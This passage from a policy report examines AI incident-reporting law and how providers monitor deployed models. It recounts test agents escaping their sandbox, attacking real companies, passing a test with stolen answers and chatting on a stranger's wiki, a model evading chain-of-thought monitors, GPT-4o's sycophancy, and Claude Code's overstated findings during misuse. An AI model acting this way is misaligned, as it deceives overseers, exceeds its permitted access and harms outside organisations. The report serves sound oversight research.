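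The prototype is a harder case. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release this model and had deactivated it after the incident. The Commission told the journalist Soares that providers' duties cover a model's whole life, including training (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). On this view, a provider must report what a model does in testing, even if no customer has used it.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. A model that is later sold fits the Commission's view fairly well, because testing it was a stage in making a product. A prototype that its maker never intends to sell fits less well, and the Act's research exemption adds to the doubt. If the prototype had been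 the only model involved, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it didn't have to report.

The Commission seems unlikely to accept that argument. Constantin reports that the Commission, in its first requests for information, asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which concerns testing at least as much as sale. The question will come up again, because on 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

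#### Did OpenAI owe a report in the United States?

Arnold and Llerena think it arguably did not. The incident caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, so it did not fit the three categories that require harm. That left the category for deception.

Its conditions do not depend on whether a model has been released, so the prototype's status matters less than in Europe. The first condition is deception. The agents tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers after getting past its restrictions, which could count as deception. But they may just have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

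The exception for tests gives OpenAI less protection, because the behaviour arguably fell outside what the test was meant to elicit. OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skills in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm to some degree, and they consider this break-in far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented" and said it showed these hacking abilities working in the real world. It would be awkward for the company to tell a regulator that the same event revealed no material increase in risk.

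Still, all the conditions must be met, and OpenAI could contest each one. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that these laws make a developer decide whether a model deceived it or has become more dangerous before it knows whether to report. Officials often need the facts in a report to judge those questions.

#### Earlier warnings

OpenAI's technical report also describes near-incidents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a test, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal OpenAI service. The company took it offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the public internet the next day. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

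Neither alert clearly required a report in Europe or the United States, because nobody outside the company had yet suffered serious harm. Under the Code, the alerts look like near misses that OpenAI should have considered in its own risk assessment. If OpenAI had been required to report such events, the AI Office might have been warned before the break-in. It is doubtful that the Office could have done anything in a week, especially as its enforcement powers began only in August.

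### RubyGems and the wiki

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents were less damaging, and they are more useful for finding where the threshold lies.

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software packages. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had filed no formal report.

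The facts are not enough to establish Soares's claim that the Act required that missing report. Euractiv itself notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. If the agents tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the event resembles a near miss, which needs no separate report. If they succeeded and caused a serious breach, OpenAI should have known by the time the researchers published, and the five days for reporting would have run out on 16 September. Whether the Act required a report therefore depends partly on what the agents did, which OpenAI and the researchers dispute. Without a report, the AI Office must request this information.

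In the other case, which dates from the spring, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a discussion board. According to Hennis, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

Hennis finds it hard to fit this episode into the Act's definition. It killed nobody and disrupted no infrastructure, and filling a disused website with agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported it anyway. Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed a report about the wiki. Euractiv, which had its own contact with the Commission, wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable, and it fits the legal analysis better.

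The wiki may still have been worth knowing about. Agents that start using a stranger's website to communicate are doing something their developer did not plan, and the technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes agents exchanging messages before and during it. The wiki is trivial if the reporting threshold is based on harm, but a threshold based on unexpected behaviour might have brought it to the AI Office's attention months earlier. Hennis also notes that Measure 3.5 lists searching public forums as a monitoring method, so the Code had already described a way to find the wiki.

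The Code's deadlines cover reports to authorities, so a company can meet them all without publishing anything about the incident. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster, and disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions. It disclosed these cases under its own policy, which it can change.

### How should a reporting system work?

Researchers have proposed many reporting systems for AI, and their designs and aims differ and sometimes conflict. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no earlier comprehensive analysis of when each design is appropriate. Much of the argument therefore relies on evidence from older industries and the few AI incidents that have become public.

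#### Mandatory or voluntary

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that companies know far more about their models than governments do, and have reasons to keep bad news to themselves. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. OpenAI's experience partly supports them. The company disclosed the Hugging Face incident within two days of noticing suspicious activity, and then received formal demands for more information. The public learnt of the RubyGems activity only because outsiders investigated it.

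A reporting duty needs a threshold, but a high one can make reports almost useless. If a law requires a report only after fifty people have died, the government will already know. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. More generally, they would base the duty on the events most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures.

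"Unexpected" is hard to enforce because a company can always say that it was not surprised. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories by regulation as it learns which events matter. A broad duty would also produce many more reports, which the AI Office's small staff might struggle to read. To reduce the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports and longer deadlines for events that need no rapid response. If a quick report would hinder containing an incident, the company could first file a simple notice, then a fuller report once the incident is resolved or officials ask for it.

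Voluntary reporting can still be useful for events below the legal threshold. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily report near misses to a confidential programme run by NASA, while the law requires reports of accidents. A similar channel for AI could collect events like the wiki without anyone having to decide whether they were serious.

#### Public or confidential

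The EU keeps the information that providers send to the AI Office confidential because companies will say more if their trade secrets are safe, and because an early public report could show criminals a weakness before anyone has repaired it. As a result, outsiders cannot check whether a company reported on time. For example, the public doesn't know when the report on the Hugging Face incident reached the regulator. Publishing the date and category of each report would let outsiders check this without revealing how an attack worked.

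Publicity also brings in expertise that regulators lack. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies analysed the Hugging Face break-in within days, using only public facts. METR and Redwood Research later examined the models' behaviour for OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to share reports with other governments when the details are too sensitive to publish. Article 78 of the AI Act allows this under confidentiality agreements, but some American state laws restrict what an agency may pass on. A state office could therefore hold evidence of a national security risk that it is not allowed to give to the officials who deal with such risks.

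#### Blame-free or punitive

The aviation programme works partly because pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and because they report to NASA, which cannot punish them. An AI provider, by contrast, reports to the AI Office, and the Commission can fine the provider based on the Office's findings.

The Code softens this with a recital in which signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. But the recital does not grant immunity, and the AI Office can still use a report to investigate. In its commentary, act legal compares the recital with the EU's data breach rules, under which notifying the authorities does not automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

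Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could neglect its security, report the resulting break-in and face no consequences. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules against corporate irresponsibility, backed by fines that deter. Reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or not at all.

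A regulator can reduce the conflict by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself, so that a company risks less by reporting early and cooperating than by waiting for outsiders to find out. The Commission's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first evidence of whether this is true in the EU. If the Commission is no more lenient with them for volunteering documents, other providers will have a reason to interpret "serious" as narrowly as they can.

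## How do providers detect new risks in a model that people are using?

People send the largest AI companies millions of messages a day, more than any staff could read, so providers need software to pick out conversations for people to review. They also need other ways to learn about harm that leaves no trace in a conversation or happens on computers they do not control. Providers have published error rates for only a few of their methods, and even a very accurate method produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare.

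### Automatic classifiers

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that scores text for signs of a particular harm. The provider can run it on the user's request, the model's answer or both. If the score is too high, the system can block the answer, record the conversation or send it for another check.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic developed to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could get the model to word a dangerous answer in a way that looked harmless without the question. The newer version checks the two together while the model is still writing. To save computing power, a lightweight first check screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a second check that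 uses more. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second check.

Anthropic tried the final version on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. These figures include both correct and mistaken flags, and do not measure how much harmful content was missed. To estimate that, Anthropic relied on testers, who spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. None found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The result applies only to these weapons and does not show how well Anthropic detects other risks, such as fraud.

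Anthropic's general safety classifiers did less well in an older comparison. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared them with another AI model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group asking for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-plays on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The comparison treats the rating model as correct, although it makes mistakes too. A conversation that the classifiers missed did not necessarily cause harm, because the model may have refused the request.

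AI agents create a different problem because they can do damage that their users never asked for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now monitors for such behaviour whenever an outside customer's copy of the model uses tools. The system is similar to one OpenAI uses internally, which also reads the model's chain of thought.

A model's chain of thought is becoming a less reliable source of evidence. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do this, not that it tends to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025),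 in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that a model trained not to write suspicious thoughts may hide its reasoning and still produce the bad result.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

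The provider can then run a second, more careful check on the flagged conversations alone. If that check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, the numbers are as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

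If each conversation took five minutes to review, a person would need about 840 hours to review everything the classifier flags, but less than 16 hours to review what remains after the second check. However, the second check increases the number of harmful conversations the provider misses from 5 to about 14.

The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation that the classifier wrongly flagged than any other harmless conversation. But two AI models with similar training may well make the same mistakes, for instance about Dungeons & Dragons. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of the alarms would be real. Human reviewers are useful partly because they tend to make different mistakes from the software.

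Anthropic's published flag rate of 0.05% leads to a similar result. Ten million exchanges would produce 5,000 alarms, and even if these included all 100 harmful exchanges, 98% of the alarms would be false. OpenAI also uses checks in sequence. According to its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, small, fast classifiers select what a slower reasoning model examines. The slower model sometimes runs in the background so that users do not have to wait.

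### What a clean sample proves

A provider could also have people read a random sample of conversations, including ones its classifiers didn't flag. But even if they find nothing harmful, there could still be harmful conversations that are too rare to show up in the sample.

If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a share *p* of all conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* random conversations include none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

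If a sample of 3,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 harmful conversations in 10 million. In the example above, only 1 conversation in 100,000 was harmful, so a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 97% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the provider would need to find no harmful conversations in a sample of 300,000.

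The rule also assumes that the readers recognise every harmful conversation. If they recognise only 60%, finding none in 3,000 conversations is only as informative as finding none in 1,800 with perfect recognition, and the possible rate of harmful conversations rises to 1 in 600.

### Suspicious accounts and human investigators

Some misuse becomes visible only when the provider looks at several conversations together. A request for search-engine keywords is harmless, but hundreds of accounts asking for keywords on the same topic may belong to a spam operation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives other examples, such as people who repeatedly probe the provider's safeguards, coordinate across accounts, or disguise threats as routine research. Another example is a thief who uses a stolen password to get into a company's account. The thief's requests may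 look ordinary one at a time but not fit how that company normally uses the model.

People usually have to interpret these signals. Tamkin and colleagues describe a small authorised team at Anthropic that could read flagged conversations and remove accounts. OpenAI also uses account signals to adjust the model's behaviour. According to its system card, it trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk.

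None of these documents gives an error rate for flagged accounts. This rate matters to outside testers because their probing can look like a criminal's. Investigators can also lose track of a criminal who opens new accounts with different payment details or switches to another provider.

### Clio, from conversations to patterns

A classifier looks for harms that somebody has already defined. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, partly to find uses that nobody had anticipated. It works in six steps:

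1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are similar.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
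5. Another AI check removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy and on a map, so that staff can move from a broad subject such as writing to a narrow one such as dark comedy.

Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars in 2024, according to Tamkin and colleagues. At that rate, 10 million would cost about 4,900 dollars, so price is not a major obstacle to running such an analysis often.

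To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that in a manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group.

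Both results concern conversation topics. The original study did not validate Clio's judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which are often what a safety team wants to know. Anthropic warns that Clio tends to overstate problems, partly because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. For example, it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If Clio is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a fault in every one. Anthropic therefore advises against using the size of Clio's groups of conversations to estimate how common a harm is.

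Outside researchers faced a related problem when they designed studies for Clio in 2026. Anthropic explains in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading groups, and that the mistake is hard to catch because nobody reads the original conversations.

Anthropic uses different privacy rules when it runs Clio for safety than when it runs it for research. For research, the company promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that its employees get no access to raw conversations. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety, Anthropic leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts and then read flagged conversations.

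Even without minimum sizes, Clio is poor at finding one extreme case, such as a person planning an attack, because it looks for patterns across many conversations and one person may not form a pattern. It is more useful for discovering which harms the classifiers overlook, and this kind of analysis produced the 60% and 31% figures above.

### User feedback

Providers can learn from user feedback what happened after a conversation ended, but only if users connect the harm with the model's answer and report it. Providers do not know how many problems go unreported.

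Complaints are also a poor measure of harm. In early results from an Oxford study that Anthropic describes, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed with them. A provider that treated every complaint as a fault might therefore weaken correct refusals. Users may also not complain when an answer wrongly reassures them.

Reports are more useful when someone can combine them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. In each task, staff occasionally notice missing information, but too rarely to reveal a trend. By pooling the reports, the hospital discovers that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. A model's provider could do the same across thousands of customers, if those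 customers passed on their reports.

### Testing the live model again

Providers can repeat their tests after release to find out whether an update has made the model worse or a new jailbreak works. Customers have reason to do this too because, as Kellogg and colleagues point out, they may not know when a supplier has changed a model.

Providers that repeat a test need a rule for deciding when a lower score reflects more than chance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The tester first decides how large a drop in performance is tolerable, then calculates whether the evidence shows a larger one. Suppose a model answered 92% of medical questions correctly at release and now answers 89% correctly, and the provider tolerates a drop of two points. With 1,000 questions in each test, a model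 that had declined by exactly two points would show a drop of three or more about one time in five. With 10,000 questions, this would happen less than one time in a hundred, so the provider could be fairly confident that the decline exceeded two points.

Dolin and colleagues wrote about software that predicts diagnoses and medical risks, and excluded language models. Even for that simpler software, they found that correct answers to check predictions against are scarce, because someone has to establish what was wrong with each patient. A conversation with a chatbot may have no single correct answer. Kellogg and colleagues suggest having AI judges screen the answers and people review the ones they flag, but the judges also need testing.

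A provider can make its tests more realistic by taking examples from real use. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and it continues to monitor the same categories of harm after release. Because OpenAI chose difficult examples, the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. A model that fails 10% of the tests may fail in a far smaller share of real conversations.

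Test scores from different dates also can't be compared directly if the test has changed. Within three weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had updated some of its tests for misaligned behaviour and corrected the model's health scores after discovering a faulty set-up. Both changes were probably improvements, but after changes like these a provider needs to rerun the old model on the new test before concluding anything from a different score.

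### Forums, code repositories and malware

Some evidence of misuse is public. People post jailbreaks on forums and publish software built on AI models, and security companies collect samples of malware. A provider can search these sources to find uses that are not apparent from its own logs. For example, if a malware sample contains one of the provider's API keys, the provider can identify the account and examine its history.

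The evidence linking misuse to a particular model is usually weaker. Code seldom shows which model wrote it, and a person who boasts on a forum about a jailbreak may be exaggerating. Criminals who use private channels leave nothing for the provider to search. As with user feedback, nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how much misuse occurred.

### Models on other people's machines

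Methods based on logs don't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users run these models on their own computers, so the provider receives no record of their use, and users can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. They also report that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for generating images of child sexual abuse.

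Developers can make such models easier to identify by training them to give their name and version when asked, or by putting a hidden pattern, called a watermark, into their parameters. Researchers are also developing ways to tell whether one model is a modified copy of another. If investigators seize a criminal's computer, these methods may help them work out which model was on it.

Other watermarks are embedded in the model's output. A text model can use certain words slightly more often than chance would predict, and an image generator can alter pixels in ways people do not notice. Software that checks for these patterns can then recognise the output, which helps researchers study how widely AI-generated material spreads.

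These techniques help after someone has found a suspicious model or image. They do not show the provider what people are doing with their private copies or stop them from doing it. They are also easy to defeat. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fairly simple editing removed or degraded the marks, or in which attackers forged them, which could lead investigators to blame the wrong model. Someone who runs a text model at home may also be able to switch off the software that adds the watermark. The provider of an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on public sources and on reports from the businesses and researchers who use the model.

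### Business customers whose data the provider does not keep

Many businesses have paid for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. A bank or law firm may need this to meet its duties to clients. The provider can still check each exchange as it happens, but it cannot compare it with earlier ones. A hacker could ask for a list of a company's servers on Monday and a way into one of them on Thursday, and the provider would be unable to review the two requests together.

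Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches to storing conversations in August. Anthropic had begun to require 30 days of storage with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention and announced a system called Private Safety Processing. Under this system, either the customer stores the conversations or OpenAI stores them encrypted, with keys held by the customer. Automated software searches for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem.

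Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that analyses a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's own cloud account. The system sends its alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. According to the company's *Covered Models* page, until then eligible customers can use its most capable public models with zero data retention, although its real-time classifiers still check all their traffic.

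Both systems can detect patterns that a check of single exchanges would miss, but they limit what the provider learns. OpenAI may know that a customer's traffic contained a serious cyber risk without knowing what the model did, which it would need to know to improve its safeguards or write a full incident report. Under Anthropic's system, the customer investigates its own alerts. This suits a bank with a stolen password, but it is less reassuring if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI keeps some control over this risk by reserving the right, in its developer documentation, to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

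### Divided tasks and slow harms

A careful attacker can divide a task among several accounts or companies. One company's model might translate a technical article, a second might explain the chemistry and a third might help order equipment, so each provider would see only a request that looks innocent. Keeping records for longer does not solve this, because the missing parts are in other companies' records. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio could miss misuse spread over requests to different models.

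Other harms develop over months without any conversation that looks dangerous. A lonely user may gradually stop seeing friends, and a doctor who relies on AI summaries may lose the ability to read a file without one. To notice such changes, the provider would have to follow the same people over time and know something about their lives outside the chat. Clio's research version can't do this because each study draws a new random sample. Thirty days of logs would also cover too short a period.

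OpenAI partly addresses the most urgent cases with a safeguard it calls "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations so that the model can detect a risk of self-harm or violence that isn't evident from any single message. For slower effects, surveys and long-term studies of volunteers are probably more informative than a provider's logs.

### The privacy objection

Most of these methods work better when the provider keeps more data for longer. In the EU, however, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data only for specific purposes, and requires it to collect no more than it needs and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. The AI Act does not change these rules.

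The objection to keeping conversations is strong because almost all of them come from people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, the provider would store 99,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Many would contain medical, financial or legal secrets. The GDPR gives health information extra protection, and a company's legitimate interest in safety is not enough on its own to justify using it. Stored conversations can also leak, and an employee or a government might misuse them.

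Providers say they cannot detect misuse spread over several sessions if they delete each exchange immediately. Anthropic deletes retained conversations after 30 days by default, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The argument for some storage is convincing, but the choice of 30 days is harder to assess. Anthropic says only that detection requires "a meaningful period of time" and gives no evidence on how much misuse it would detect if it kept conversations for 10 or 90 days instead.

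A provider can arguably study patterns without exposing anyone. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information, so a list of Clio's groups could fall outside it. Anthropic adopts three criteria for anonymity from draft European guidelines: nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about that person, or draw a specific conclusion about them. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying unsuccessfully to identify users from the groups Anthropic had shared with researchers.

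*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) questions whether this audit was demanding enough. The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but far too difficult to be worth the likely reward, and plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues want a mathematical guarantee of privacy instead. Larger groups would make individuals harder to identify, but would also hide more of the small, unusual patterns that might reveal a new risk.

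This dispute concerns Clio's research version. Anthropic cannot justify the safety version on the grounds of anonymity, because it deliberately lets authorised staff trace results to accounts. It has to show instead that the monitoring is necessary and that it limits who can read the conversations and for how long. Storage under the customer's control would reduce the intrusion, but OpenAI and Anthropic designed it for businesses, and a person who discusses an illness with a chatbot on a private account has no comparable option.

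## What has monitoring after release found, and what has it missed?

Most evidence from monitoring consists of private conversations, so outsiders learn of it mainly through reports that providers choose to publish. A few problems became known instead because users complained or the results appeared in public.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

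Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. The company released the update anyway, because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints after the release. OpenAI spent two days studying user feedback and its own data, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

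OpenAI applied its first remedy about three days after the rollout began and finished withdrawing the update about two days later. Its account does not separate the influence of the complaints from that of its internal data, so it is unclear whether the company would have reacted as quickly without the complaints.

OpenAI missed the problem partly because its release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The trial with real users measured success partly by the same kind of ratings, so a model that pleased people too much would do well in it.

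Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification for its models already had an entire section on avoiding flattery.

Outsiders had little information about the update because OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and had not announced it. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its system prompt. To find the cause, he compared that prompt with the one in use after OpenAI withdrew the update. But OpenAI traces the fault to training and had changed the prompt as a quick fix, so the differences he found may have been that fix.

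OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if the ratings looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

### Users in distress

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress:

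| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the 0.07% into roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. On the same basis, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. In the second row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

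To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress in a conversation, had outside clinicians review the guides, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. The company accepts that this method wrongly flags some people.

Even a small error rate could greatly change the result. If the 0.15% for suicidal planning is a simple count of flagged users, and the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms and the true share would be only 0.05%. If the system instead raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true share would be 0.3%, six times as high as in the first case. OpenAI did not publish either error rate with its estimates, and warned that those estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

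More accurate figures would still not show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help, and the estimates do not cover what happened to people afterwards. To find out whether chatbot use caused the illness, researchers would have to follow users over a long period and compare them with similar people who do not use chatbots.

OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 handled these conversations better. In real traffic, its answers about mental health fell short of the company's standards 65% less often than those of the 15 August version. On more than 1,000 test conversations, automated graders judged 92% of the new version's answers acceptable, compared with 27% for the earlier one. An OpenAI addendum notes that these conversations were again deliberately difficult and did not represent ordinary traffic. Before the update, GPT-5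 had been on the market for weeks with a weakness that the standard tests did not measure.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement, but against a different baseline. They judged 39% fewer answers on severe mental-health symptoms undesirable from the new model than from GPT-4o, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 65%. The clinicians also agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, while choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

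OpenAI did not say in its announcement when or how it first noticed the problem, so the delay cannot be calculated. It said it had sent sensitive conversations to safer models, given users more access to crisis helplines, and added reminders to take breaks. It also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

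In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

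The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or trying a password, that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second.

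Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them and informing affected organisations and the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began working on earlier warnings of autonomous attacks. The public learnt of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

This is good evidence that a provider can discover an attack through its own monitoring, but not that it can do so quickly. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, and some break-ins had succeeded before it stopped the campaign. The 80–90% figure measures effort rather than success, and Claude often overstated its findings, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Outsiders cannot check the estimate or the attribution, because the report contains no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in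 their own records.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does include such traces. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that criminals and lone hackers had adopted the spies' methods. In one case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

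Anthropic found no hacking that used its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and points to their stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been on general release only since June, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### Russian and Iranian propaganda

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two propaganda campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the campaign set up a fake research centre and hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. It also produced fake leaked documents, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

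The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, which helped OpenAI catch them, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish outlet covered it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

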